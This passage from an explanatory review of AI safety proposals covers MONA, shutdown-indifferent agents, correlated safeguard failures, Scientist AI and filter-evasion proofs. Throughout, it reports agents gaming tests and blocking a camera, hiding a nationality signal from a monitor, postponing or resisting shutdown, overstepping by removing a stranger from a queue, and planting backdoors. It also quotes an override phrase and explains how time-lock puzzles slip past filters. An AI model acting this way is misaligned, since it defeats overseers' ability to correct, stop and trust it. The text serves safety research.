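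This partly concedes MIRI's complaint that developers don't understand their models as nuclear engineers understand a reactor. A monitor can still be useful without a full explanation if it detects the right thing often enough. But developers will be tempted to train the model until the monitor stops flagging problems. Dung and Mai warn that this could teach a model to deceive more effectively, since it could keep the behaviour and change only the activity that the monitor detects. Monitoring a model's written reasoning or actions has a similar weakness.

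### Rewarding steps that make sense to an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose to change what reinforcement learning gives credit for. Ordinarily, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it, so an agent can learn to take a step that gains nothing now because it pays off later. This is how AI systems learn to plan, but it is also how they learn to tamper with a test early on in order to pass it later. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", works differently:

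1. The agent takes a step.
2. An overseer scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The overseer can be a person, or an AI trained to predict what people would approve of.
3. Training makes steps with high scores more likely, and ignores any reward that arrives later.

The two methods therefore maximise different things:

ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards
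MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of the step

The agent can still carry out long tasks because the overseer looks ahead for it, but it has no reason to learn a long scheme that makes sense only to the agent.

DeepMind's simplest test shows the difference. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every step it takes. A camera watches the hole and ends the run when the first box goes in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole. Suppose that the honest route takes 6 steps and the trick takes 20. Then

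honest route = 1 − 6 × 0.01 = 0.94
blocking the camera = 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

and ordinary training teaches the agent to block the camera. Under MONA, the overseer scores each step by how well the task would go if the agent continued honestly. After a first step towards the hole, 5 steps remain, which is worth 0.95. After a first step towards the camera, the agent would have to turn round, so 7 steps remain, which is worth 0.93. Subtracting 0.01 for the step itself gives 0.94 against 0.92, and the agent heads for the hole. The 1.80 never enters the calculation.

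Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a small Gemini model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward if the tests were valid and the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so easy that bad programs passed. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate hidden tests.

In the other task, the model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to use that tone in its decision. The monitor detected almost none of this. The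 model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, although it had the same monitor and the same rewards for each step.

Training had reinforced the agents' habit of searching for scoring code, which contributed to the Hugging Face attack. MONA addresses this problem because a search would earn credit only if the overseer thought it was a sensible way to do the exercise, regardless of whether it later helped the agent pass.

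MONA has several limits, most of which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. It does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that prints the answers the tests expect. The agent also still has a reason to make a bad step look good to the overseer. Because MONA only removes an incentive that reinforcement learning creates, it does not remove any motives that a model has picked up by imitating human writing. Bengio considers such imitation the other main source of the danger.

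The overseer must also judge a step without knowing its result. When the researchers based approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the hidden nationality code came back. This rules out the easiest way of scoring steps automatically. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of agents built for long tasks, concludes that detailed supervision helps, but at a cost "no agentic setting can pay per task". At one minute per step, a person would need more than eight hours to score a single attempt at a 500-step task, and training requires a great many attempts. In practice, another AI would have to do most of the scoring.

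Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested such an overseer, one that had learned from examples, on the camera task. In DeepMind's published data, an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs, while one trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never blocked it and completed the task honestly in 99.9%. The best of Heath's agents also never blocked the camera, but it completed the task honestly in only 11.9% of runs. Heath trained the agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they had little chance to learn either to do the task or to block the camera. Whether MONA works with a fallible AI overseer on long, realistic tasks is still unknown.

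Training agents with MONA would also make them somewhat less capable. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that leading players thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems. They intend it for future ones whose plans people can no longer evaluate. A company that adopted it then would have to give up some of its agents' best ideas while its competitors kept theirs.

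### Agents indifferent to when people shut them down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, assumes that alignment training may fail and asks how to make sure that even a misaligned agent lets people switch it off.

Current agents usually stop when asked, at least if they can tell who is asking. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recordings of programming work and gave seven models a tool for checking whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models refused, postponed or simply carried on in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the kind of work. The researchers also removed the signature tool, and hid fake stop requests in the files that the agents had to read. The results for five of the models, on tasks done through a command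 line, were:

| Model | Did not stop, with signature tool | Did not stop, without it | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

If shutdown requests are unsigned, an agent that obeys nearly all of them is also easy for a stranger to switch off. Much of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, and a simple tool for checking signatures removes most of it. But some agents carried on even after confirming that a request was genuine. Kimi K3 checked one signature and then postponed the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

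These low rates are encouraging evidence about present training, but they measure how agents respond after they receive a request. The theory of instrumental goals is mainly about agents that would prevent the request or make it useless, and Thornley's proposal is meant for such agents.

Thornley thinks of everything an agent does before shutdown as a "life". He wants to train agents that prefer some lives to others of the same length, but have no preference between lives of different lengths. Having no preference means choosing at random, even if one of the options is improved. Similarly, a person might prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to mint without, but choose at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. No improvement, however large, would make Thornley's agent prefer a longer life.

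Together with some other conditions, Thornley proves, this leads an agent to compare plans separately for each length of life and to ignore how likely each length is. Suppose that an agent wants only to make paperclips, and people may switch it off after an hour or leave it running for a day. It can leave the off switch alone, or spend some of its time disabling it:

| Plan | Paperclips if it runs for an hour | Paperclips if it runs for a day | Chance of shutdown after an hour | Average |
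|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 |
| Disable the switch | 8 | 90 | 10% | 81.8 |

An ordinary agent compares the averages and disables the switch. Thornley's agent compares 10 with 8 and 100 with 90, so it leaves the switch alone. Its goal is as useless to people as before, but it has no reason to resist them.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe how to train this indifference. The agent plays the same small game many times and can choose between a short run and a long one. It scores points for doing well given the length it has chosen, and the training procedure multiplies the points by

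0.9^(earlier runs of this length − all earlier runs ÷ number of lengths)

On the second run, with two lengths available, repeating the first choice multiplies the score by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent would score highest by alternating, but it can't remember what it chose before, so the best it can do is choose at random every time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested whether this lesson carries over to cases like the paperclip example. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 multiple-choice problems, then gave the models 500 new problems in which they could pay to make an early shutdown less likely. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of problems in which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to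 almost none.

That is a real effect on kinds of problems the models had not trained on, but a 23% chance of tampering with an off switch is still far too high. Llama also generalized too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so had no downside or improved its score for every length of life. Nobody has yet tried the method on a leading model or on an agent doing real work.

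Thorstad objects that indifferent agents are less useful. In one of the training games, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or press a button for more time and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent takes the 4, but an indifferent one chooses at random and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the indifferent agent would average 501 and lose almost half of what it could have earned. The number of points lost grows without limit as the second coin's value increases.

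Thornley replies that such an agent would still work well in practice, much as a person could work well while certain that nothing they did would affect when they died. This is fairly convincing for an office agent, because its users should decide how long it runs. It is less convincing for an agent that must be careful to stay in operation, such as a delivery robot. A robot that ignored its chance of crashing would have no reason to take a slower, safer road unless its goals also counted the damage from a crash.

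Indifference also leaves some dangers in place. In the discussion of the later version, a reader asked whether an indifferent agent might start other agents that do resist shutdown. The reply was that the training does not rule this out, but that exact copies would also be indifferent and the agent would not sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing. An indifferent agent could also do great damage before anyone thought to switch it off, as OpenAI's agents did for days in July.

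Thornley calls the proposal a third line of defence, behind training agents to do what people want and training them not to resist shutdown. He expects indifference to be easier to teach than either, because developers can measure the length of a run exactly but can only estimate whether an agent shares their values. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether indifference is easier to teach reliably.

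### Whether the safeguards fail together

Since none of these methods is reliable on its own, developers combine them, which helps less if the same dangerous actions get past all of them. Suppose that each of three safeguards stops 90% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 action in 1,000. If they always fail together, it is 100 in 1,000. Most real cases lie somewhere between. In the table below, each safeguard still misses 100 actions in 1,000, but some of these exploit a weakness that all three share:

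| Actions in 1,000 that exploit a shared weakness | Actions in 1,000 that get past all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | about 11 |
| 50 | about 50 |
| 100 | 100 |

A shared weakness that affects only 1% of dangerous actions therefore makes the system about ten times worse. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the 11 only to 10. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that fails for different reasons would be much better, even if the new one caught only 80% of dangerous actions.

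Dung and Mai tried to work out which safeguards share weaknesses. They took seven ways of making AI safe and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged which conditions apply to which methods. Rewarding what human raters like and rewarding what an AI rater likes turned out to share five:

- The model's abilities grow beyond what the rater can judge, or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
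- Narrow training has broad side effects. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated conversations.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model behaves well in training but draws the wrong lesson for new situations.

Methods that change a model's internal activity share only two of these weaknesses, early pretence and wrong lessons. Dung and Mai think combining them with debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, is promising. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, though the two debaters could collude. In their analysis, only wrong lessons would make both methods fail. However, nobody has shown that debate works for training a leading model. The methods with the fewest weaknesses, including Bengio's Scientist AI, would reduce performance the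 most.

These are Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. But the same reasoning can be applied to the newer proposals. MONA relies on an overseer who can tell good steps from bad ones, so if judging became too hard, it would fail along with methods that rely on human or AI raters. Thornley's method doesn't need anyone to judge the agent's work, so it is a more independent safeguard, but it would still fail if the agent learned the wrong lesson from training.

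The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that safeguards can fail for the same reason. When Claude Mythos 5 wrote that the real internet was a simulation, the monitor reading its reasoning accepted the claim. The same false belief defeated both the model's training and the monitor, which worked far better once Anthropic hid the reasoning from it.

Lu and Bengio draw a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents. They recommend partly independent controls, including a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel, so that the agent can't write to the monitor or tell that it is there. This would prevent some shared failures, but Anthropic's experience suggests that developers should also be careful about which of the agent's words the monitor reads. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor has a drawback, however, because the reasoning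 can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out.

### What people inside the companies expect

Some people at the leading companies, who have seen models that outsiders have not, are worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in September 2026 that the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so the estimate is mainly about what companies will build next.

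Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and tests had shown the internal models were hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

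OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this last point, since the model chiefly responsible had never been released.

Neither report measures the risk. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and "many employees" could mean a minority. People who worry about safety are probably more likely to talk to a reporter about it. But commercial interest would lead employees to understate the danger, and some of those who doubt that present methods are enough are responsible for improving them.

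### Having AI do the alignment research

OpenAI's answer to the shortage of good methods is to have AI help find them. If models keep improving as quickly as they did in 2026, people working without AI may have only a few months to study each model before its successor arrives.

Bengio's objection, as he told 80,000 Hours, is that an AI people can't trust might plant backdoors in its successors' code that would help later versions of itself escape control. Experiments have shown that such a backdoor could be hard to remove. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Dung and Mai recount that the standard kinds of safety training did not reliably eliminate it, even in combination.

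In honeypot experiments at Google DeepMind, Gemini models working on real safety code did not try to sabotage it unless the researchers added special prompts, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model can do bad research without being hostile, as METR found when it had models design tests. An AI that produces hundreds of plausible but faulty safety results could mislead its developers as badly as one that does so on purpose.

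Much therefore depends on how well people can check the work. They can check some alignment work, like this year's mathematical proofs, without trusting the AI that produced it. If an AI writes a better monitor, people can test it on recordings of agents known to have misbehaved. But nobody can verify in this way that a new training method has made a model honest, since a model that had learned to pretend to be honest would produce the same results.

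A simple calculation shows what is at stake over several generations. Suppose that each generation of AI helps to design the next, and that each time there is a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw that nobody finds. Over ten generations,

chance of at least one such flaw = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If AI's help with alignment halved the chance of a hidden flaw with each new generation, the total chance would be only about 10%. If models became better at hiding flaws faster than people became better at finding them, the total would be well above 40%. The developers' plan assumes that checking for flaws will improve quickly enough, and Bengio doubts that it will.

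A company can reduce the risk by using older models to check the work of newer ones, because it has studied the older models for longer and they are less able to deceive people. Dung and Mai point out that this supervision works best when each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. After a sudden jump in capability, the older model may no longer understand the work it is checking. The sudden success of OpenAI's models against the UK institute's Zero Energy network suggests that such jumps already happen in at least some abilities.

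## Scientist AI, a design that separates prediction from goals

An AI can help design its successors safely only if people can believe its answers. Bengio wants honesty to come from the way an AI learns, so that people don't have to test for it afterwards. His design, Scientist AI, could use the same kind of neural network as today's language models and much of the same text, but it changes how developers prepare the text and what they train the network to do. The fullest account is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and 15 co-authors published in July 2026.

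### From text to a probability

Scientist AI would learn from text that software had already sorted into two kinds of record, rather than learning to imitate text as language models do. LawZero calls this sorting contextualization. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven theorem. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the source and date.

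| Original | What the training data would record |
|---|---|
| A verified temperature measurement from Zagreb | The measurement, as a fact |
| A web page claiming that the Earth is accelerating upwards | That the Flat Earth Society claimed this in 2025 |
| A forecast of global warming by 2035 | That a named source made this forecast |
| "Red is the best color" | That a named person said so |

Every entry in the right-hand column is true, even when the claim it reports is false. If flat-Earth claims flooded the internet, a language model might start to repeat them, but Fornasiere and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who make them.

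The Predictor takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from starting with a broad range of possible explanations, favouring simple ones, and reweighting each by how well it accounts for the data. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and its maker issues a press release saying that it works. If the company would do so 90% of the time for a drug that works and 60% of the time for one that doesn't, then

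chance that the drug works = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

The press release barely changes the probability that the drug works, because the company would probably have issued it either way. A hundred websites copying it would add almost nothing. If the drug then passes a trial that 80% of working drugs and only 5% of useless ones pass, the probability rises to 86%.

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for questions about the real world, so the network learns to approximate it. Bengio and his co-authors call a Predictor honest, even when it is wrong, if its answers depend only on its data and starting assumptions and not on the effects the answers might have.

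Another component, the Explainer, proposes facts that might account for a record. If the record is that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must propose that X is true. It might also propose that the speaker stood to profit from the claim, or belonged to a group that believes X. The Predictor then gives each proposal a probability. This gives the Predictor practice in judging truth in subjects such as psychology and politics, where the data contain many claims and few verified facts.

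The Explainer can also improve an answer after training. Asked whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it might propose a sketch of a proof. If the Predictor gives the sketch a 90% chance of being sound, and the conjecture a 99% chance if it is sound and 40% if it isn't, then

chance that the conjecture is true = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.4 ≈ 93%

The Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks its proposals. Users could also read the proposals to see what the answer is based on.

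### Deciding whether to release an answer

Some accurate answers are dangerous, so the scaffold checks each one before releasing it. The guardrail is not a separate network but the same Predictor, answering questions about harm:

1. The scaffold asks how likely the user's statement is.
2. It asks how likely a specified harm would be if it released that answer.
3. It asks how likely the same harm would be if it released nothing.
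4. If releasing the answer raises the risk by more than a set threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction".

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who enters, in effect, "If I do X, Y and Z, I will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin." The Predictor gives this a 55% chance of being true, and estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns that figure. LawZero doesn't give the risk of harm if the user gets no answer, or the threshold, so the values used here, 5% and 0.5, are assumptions.

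The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))
excess = log-odds(30%) − log-odds(5%) = −0.85 + 2.94 ≈ 2.1

That is well above 0.5, so the scaffold withholds the answer. An excess of 2.1 means that releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about eight.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the risk without an answer was already 29% because the user could easily find the recipe elsewhere, the excess would be only 0.05 and the scaffold would release the answer. The measure also responds to proportional changes. An answer that raised a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would have an excess of 0.69 and fail the check, while one that raised it from 29% to 36% would have an excess of 0.32 and pass. People would have to consider this when choosing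 the threshold, which Bengio thinks society should set separately for each kind of harm.

Small increases can also add up. Thirty answers that each add 0.1 would all pass the check, but if their effects accumulated, they would raise a 5% risk to about 51%. Bengio and his co-authors therefore also have to assume that an ideal Predictor's answers, taken together, stay within a total risk limit. They suggest giving the system a fixed risk budget to divide among its answers, but leave the details to future work.

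Withholding an answer must also be the safe choice. That is a reasonable assumption when someone asks for a toxin recipe, but not when a doctor needs to know within a minute whether two drugs interact.

### Training that ignores consequences

A Predictor could answer accurately most of the time but distort a few answers to cause a particular outcome. LawZero's main defence against this is a training rule called consequence invariance. Developers may score a Predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, but may not reward, penalise or select it based on the effects of its answers.

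Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks this rule because it rewards behaviour that leads to good results. Training a chatbot on people's approval also breaks it, since approval is a consequence of the answer. So does releasing several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts worked out best. Developers may still add observations of what happened after a release to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records.

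The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Bengio compared it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people do something stupid in response. He told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had expected to train such a system by rewarding its future accuracy. That could teach it to lie to get more computing power, or to prefer a world without people because it would be easier to predict. The Predictor is instead trained on past data, so it isn't rewarded for either.

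The formal version of the rule concerns future outcomes that the past gives no reason to tell apart, such as heads and tails on an untossed coin. If two Predictors differ only in that such outcomes are swapped, training must treat them alike. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* illustrates this with a marker that starts at zero on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes correct once the Predictor makes it, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what the Predictor should answer. A Predictor with a hidden goal could bring the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was left of that point and 25% whenever it was right of it.

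A Predictor that was itself fully consequence-invariant couldn't do this. If it forecast 75% at −3, it would have to forecast 25% at +3, because the two positions are mirror images. But it could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The rule therefore excludes many hidden preferences but not all, as Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

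The marker is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. LawZero describes a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and plays badly to make sure it does.

To deal with this, the scaffold asks the Predictor what would happen if the system released a particular number. A forecast q is consistent if

q = chance of the event if the system releases q

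There may be several such numbers. Suppose depositors stay calm if the forecast chance of a bank run is below 20%, which makes the true chance 5%, but panic if it is 20% or more, which makes the true chance 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be correct. There may also be no such number. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, so that the true chance is 10% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one. The scaffold could then release the closest number, just under 50%, which would be wrong by about 30 points.

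The difficult part is choosing between forecasts that would each come true if the system made them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested in March 2026 that the scaffold could ignore the consequences and pick the forecast that commits least about the future. The July paper also allows it to pick the less harmful forecast, under rules that people have written and audited. That is obviously better in the bank example. But in Bengio's example, either candidate would win an election if a trusted AI named them as the likely winner. A rule for choosing between those forecasts would help decide who governs, even if people had written it openly, so it would be safer for the system to decline to answer.

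All this requires the Predictor to answer the "what if we released this?" questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### The July 2026 safety bound

A perfect Predictor would match the posterior exactly, but real training always stops short of that. The safety theorem is about whether an imperfect Predictor might be dangerous. The designers first specify a harm, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if its answers, after passing through its own guardrail, would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit. For a harm that takes many steps, such a Predictor would have to underestimate the danger again and again, in a coordinated way. The theorem states that

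chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define these terms, Bengio and his co-authors sort all possible Predictors into bands with about the same total error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

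The proof is simple. Suppose that 90% of training runs end in a band where 1 Predictor in a billion was dangerous at the start, and 10% in a band where 2 in a billion were. If training makes dangerous Predictors at most 100 times as common in either band, then

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ 0.9 × 100 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 × 2 = 110 in a billion

The theorem uses the worse band for both, which gives 200 in a billion. The table shows how the limit changes with other invented values:

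| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the chance of a dangerous Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 200% |

The last two rows provide no information, since every probability is at most 100%. The theorem is therefore useful only if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't make them much more common, neither of which it proves.

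Bengio and his co-authors argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes coordination. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. To allow this, the guardrail might have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each user. If 1% of random Predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

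This is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are unrelated, and in practice they might well be related. A Predictor that hadn't learned that flattery can harm vulnerable people would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one Predictor in a million had that flaw, R_shell would be at least one in a million.

The paper's argument about C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could make them more common only by accident. This could happen if dangerous Predictors share some trait that training favours for other reasons. A more detailed version of the bound, in an appendix, shows that the argument could also fail if Predictors that differ greatly in their estimates of harm have nearly the same total error, because dangerous ones might then not be rare.

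Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm it. Bengio's claim to 80,000 Hours that a harmful outcome would be "astronomically unlikely" depends on the conditions holding.

A simpler result does not depend on the claim about C_bad. As computing power increases, the Predictor should approach the ideal posterior, and its guardrail should become as safe as an ideal one. This result needs fewer assumptions, but it gives no assurance about a Predictor trained with a realistic amount of computing power.

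### What the bound leaves out

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* deals with harm that comes from hidden goals in a single Predictor. It excludes several other dangers:

- Misuse. A person could deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm, or remove the guardrail.
- Honest error. The theorem judges danger by the ideal posterior, which is only as good as the data. If the data contained no sign that a new chemical was toxic, even a perfect Predictor could rate it as safe.
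- Agentic scaffolds. The theorem doesn't cover a system that uses the Predictor to choose actions.
- Several interacting Predictors. Each might be safe alone, but the theorem doesn't show that they would be safe together.
- Attacks on the system. Somebody might tamper with the training data, or write queries designed to mislead the Predictor.

LawZero has some reason to be optimistic that its design would resist attacks. Contextualization would turn the instruction "ignore all previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote those words, and nothing in the Predictor's training would lead it to obey them. But an attacker could also target the software that sorts the records.

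These exclusions matter because the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents, including hundreds working together at Hugging Face. A safe Predictor would be valuable, but the theorem would not apply to a group of agents built from it.

### An agent built on the Predictor

The agent that Bengio now hopes to build would choose the action that the Predictor rates most likely to succeed without harm. Take the man who wanted to get into a full gym class, whose agent removed a stranger from the queue. With invented numbers, and treating success and harm as independent, the choice might look like this:

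| Action | Chance of getting a place | Chance of wronging somebody | Chance of success without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the gym for an extra place | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Watch for cancellations and book at once | 35% | 0.5% | 35% |
| Remove the person at the front of the queue | 60% | 95% | 3% |

The agent would watch for cancellations. Removing somebody is the best way to get a place, but it is the worst option when the agent also considers the safety goal.

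Bengio argues that developers should train the guardrail together with the agent's policy, the part that chooses actions, because a guardrail always has some gaps. If developers trained a clever policy separately and rewarded it for getting actions approved, it would learn where those gaps were. For example, it might learn that the guardrail approves "release an inactive booking" but not "remove a customer", although both do the same thing.

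In Bengio's design, one network serves as both the policy and the guardrail, depending on the question it is given. Developers can therefore avoid training the policy too hard in areas where the guardrail is unreliable. The network would also estimate the uncertainty of each answer. If it estimated the risk of an action at 0.5%, but with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be as high as 40%, the scaffold could reject the action. Bengio thinks such estimates would help, but says the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on them.

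Wiblin asked whether such an agent would be bad at practical tasks, just as earlier language models knew a lot but struggled to use web pages. Bengio replied that it could learn from recordings of what other agents did and what happened next, without needing rewards for its own attempts. It is uncertain whether recordings would be enough, because today's agents learned much of their skill through trial and error.

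Bengio says the mathematics behind the Predictor extends to this agent, but the July paper leaves agents to later work. It also warns that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove. Improving an agent according to how many tasks it completes is training of this kind, and it is the method companies now rely on most to make agents better. They would therefore have to give it up to keep the guarantee.

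### Whether the Predictor would learn the truth

The design assumes that a network can learn what "true" means from mathematics, programs and measurements, then apply the idea to psychology or politics. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that verified facts are included mainly to teach the network a form of expression. From a theorem, the network can learn how to state that something is true, rather than that somebody said it, even though the theorem contains no information about human motives.

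Wiblin could imagine this working well in other subjects, or "completely falling apart". Bengio expected any failure to be harmless, with the Predictor unsure and giving probabilities far from 0% and 100%. That is plausible where people disagree, but less convincing where nearly everyone believes the same false claim, because the simplest explanation for its popularity may seem to be that it is true. Bengio answers that a false belief should fit badly with everything else the Predictor has learned.

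Bengio and his co-authors call this an assumption and propose ways to test it. Researchers could ask the Predictor about the same claim in different words and languages, or compare its answer to "X is true" with its answer to "an expert said X". If its estimates changed with the wording, it would not have learned what the designers intended. The paper states what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for it.

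### Whether goals could arise anyway

A network might develop a goal that nobody rewarded, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of any highly capable system. The process that forms explanations inside the Predictor might also become a planner with its own aims.

Several features of the design make such a planner less likely to succeed. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which would make it hard to carry out a plan over time. Training also penalises false estimates of harm because they depart from the posterior. If the Predictor's reasoning passes through statements in ordinary language, people can inspect it.

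These arguments are not conclusive. A network may contain beliefs that never appear in its output, and Bengio and his co-authors accept that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge. A planner might also need to distort only a few rare answers, which would barely affect the training score. They reply that this would require the kind of coordinated error that is unlikely according to the theorem, but that reply depends on the accuracy of the estimates of R_shell and C_bad.

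Another objection is that the design doesn't really separate agents from other systems. Bengio himself calls the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides what to release in order to avoid harm. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar the public from asking about agents' behaviour. This would make the Predictor harder to use as an agent, but it would also exclude many useful questions about people and companies.

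LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree, but it wants any agency to be in code that people can read and audit. This is better than leaving goals hidden in billions of connections, because an auditor can at least see what they are. But even a single readable line of code, such as "take the action most likely to succeed", can lead to actions that no auditor would foresee.

### Whether a filter can check a stronger model

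LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. A result from cryptography suggests that such guardrails have limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models accept harmful requests that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

The proof hides the request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. One kind uses repeated squaring. For example, squaring 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, gives 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut and calculate 2⁴ instead. With numbers hundreds of digits long and millions of squarings, the person who made the puzzle can still use the shortcut, but everyone else has to do all the work. If solving the puzzle takes an hour, a model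 that runs for an hour can read the request, but a filter that has one minute can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. The filter therefore can't block such prompts without also blocking innocent ones.

Checking a model's outputs can also fail. Ball and colleagues proved that for any model there could be a malicious version whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. They conclude that in some situations the only way to find out whether an action is harmful is to carry it out.

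They apply these results to Bengio's 2025 proposal, arguing that a Scientist AI less capable than the agent it checks could miss harmful requests. They also question why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI were equally capable.

The results show only that such models can exist, which doesn't mean companies are building them. The models in the proofs are contrived, and the result about outputs uses a definition of harm that neither the model nor the filter can calculate. An ordinary agent might be much easier to check. But agents have already looked for ways around their restrictions, so developers can't assume that an agent will never disguise what it is doing.

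Bengio concedes much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the fully adversarial case is "hopeless", since no guardrail is perfect and a hostile agent can look for its mistakes. His argument for training the policy and guardrail together comes closest to a reply to Ball and colleagues. It also answers their question, because companies would replace the untrusted agent with one built on the Predictor. But the argument doesn't help when LawZero adds a guardrail to somebody else's agent, which is the use closest to being ready and the most exposed to these results.

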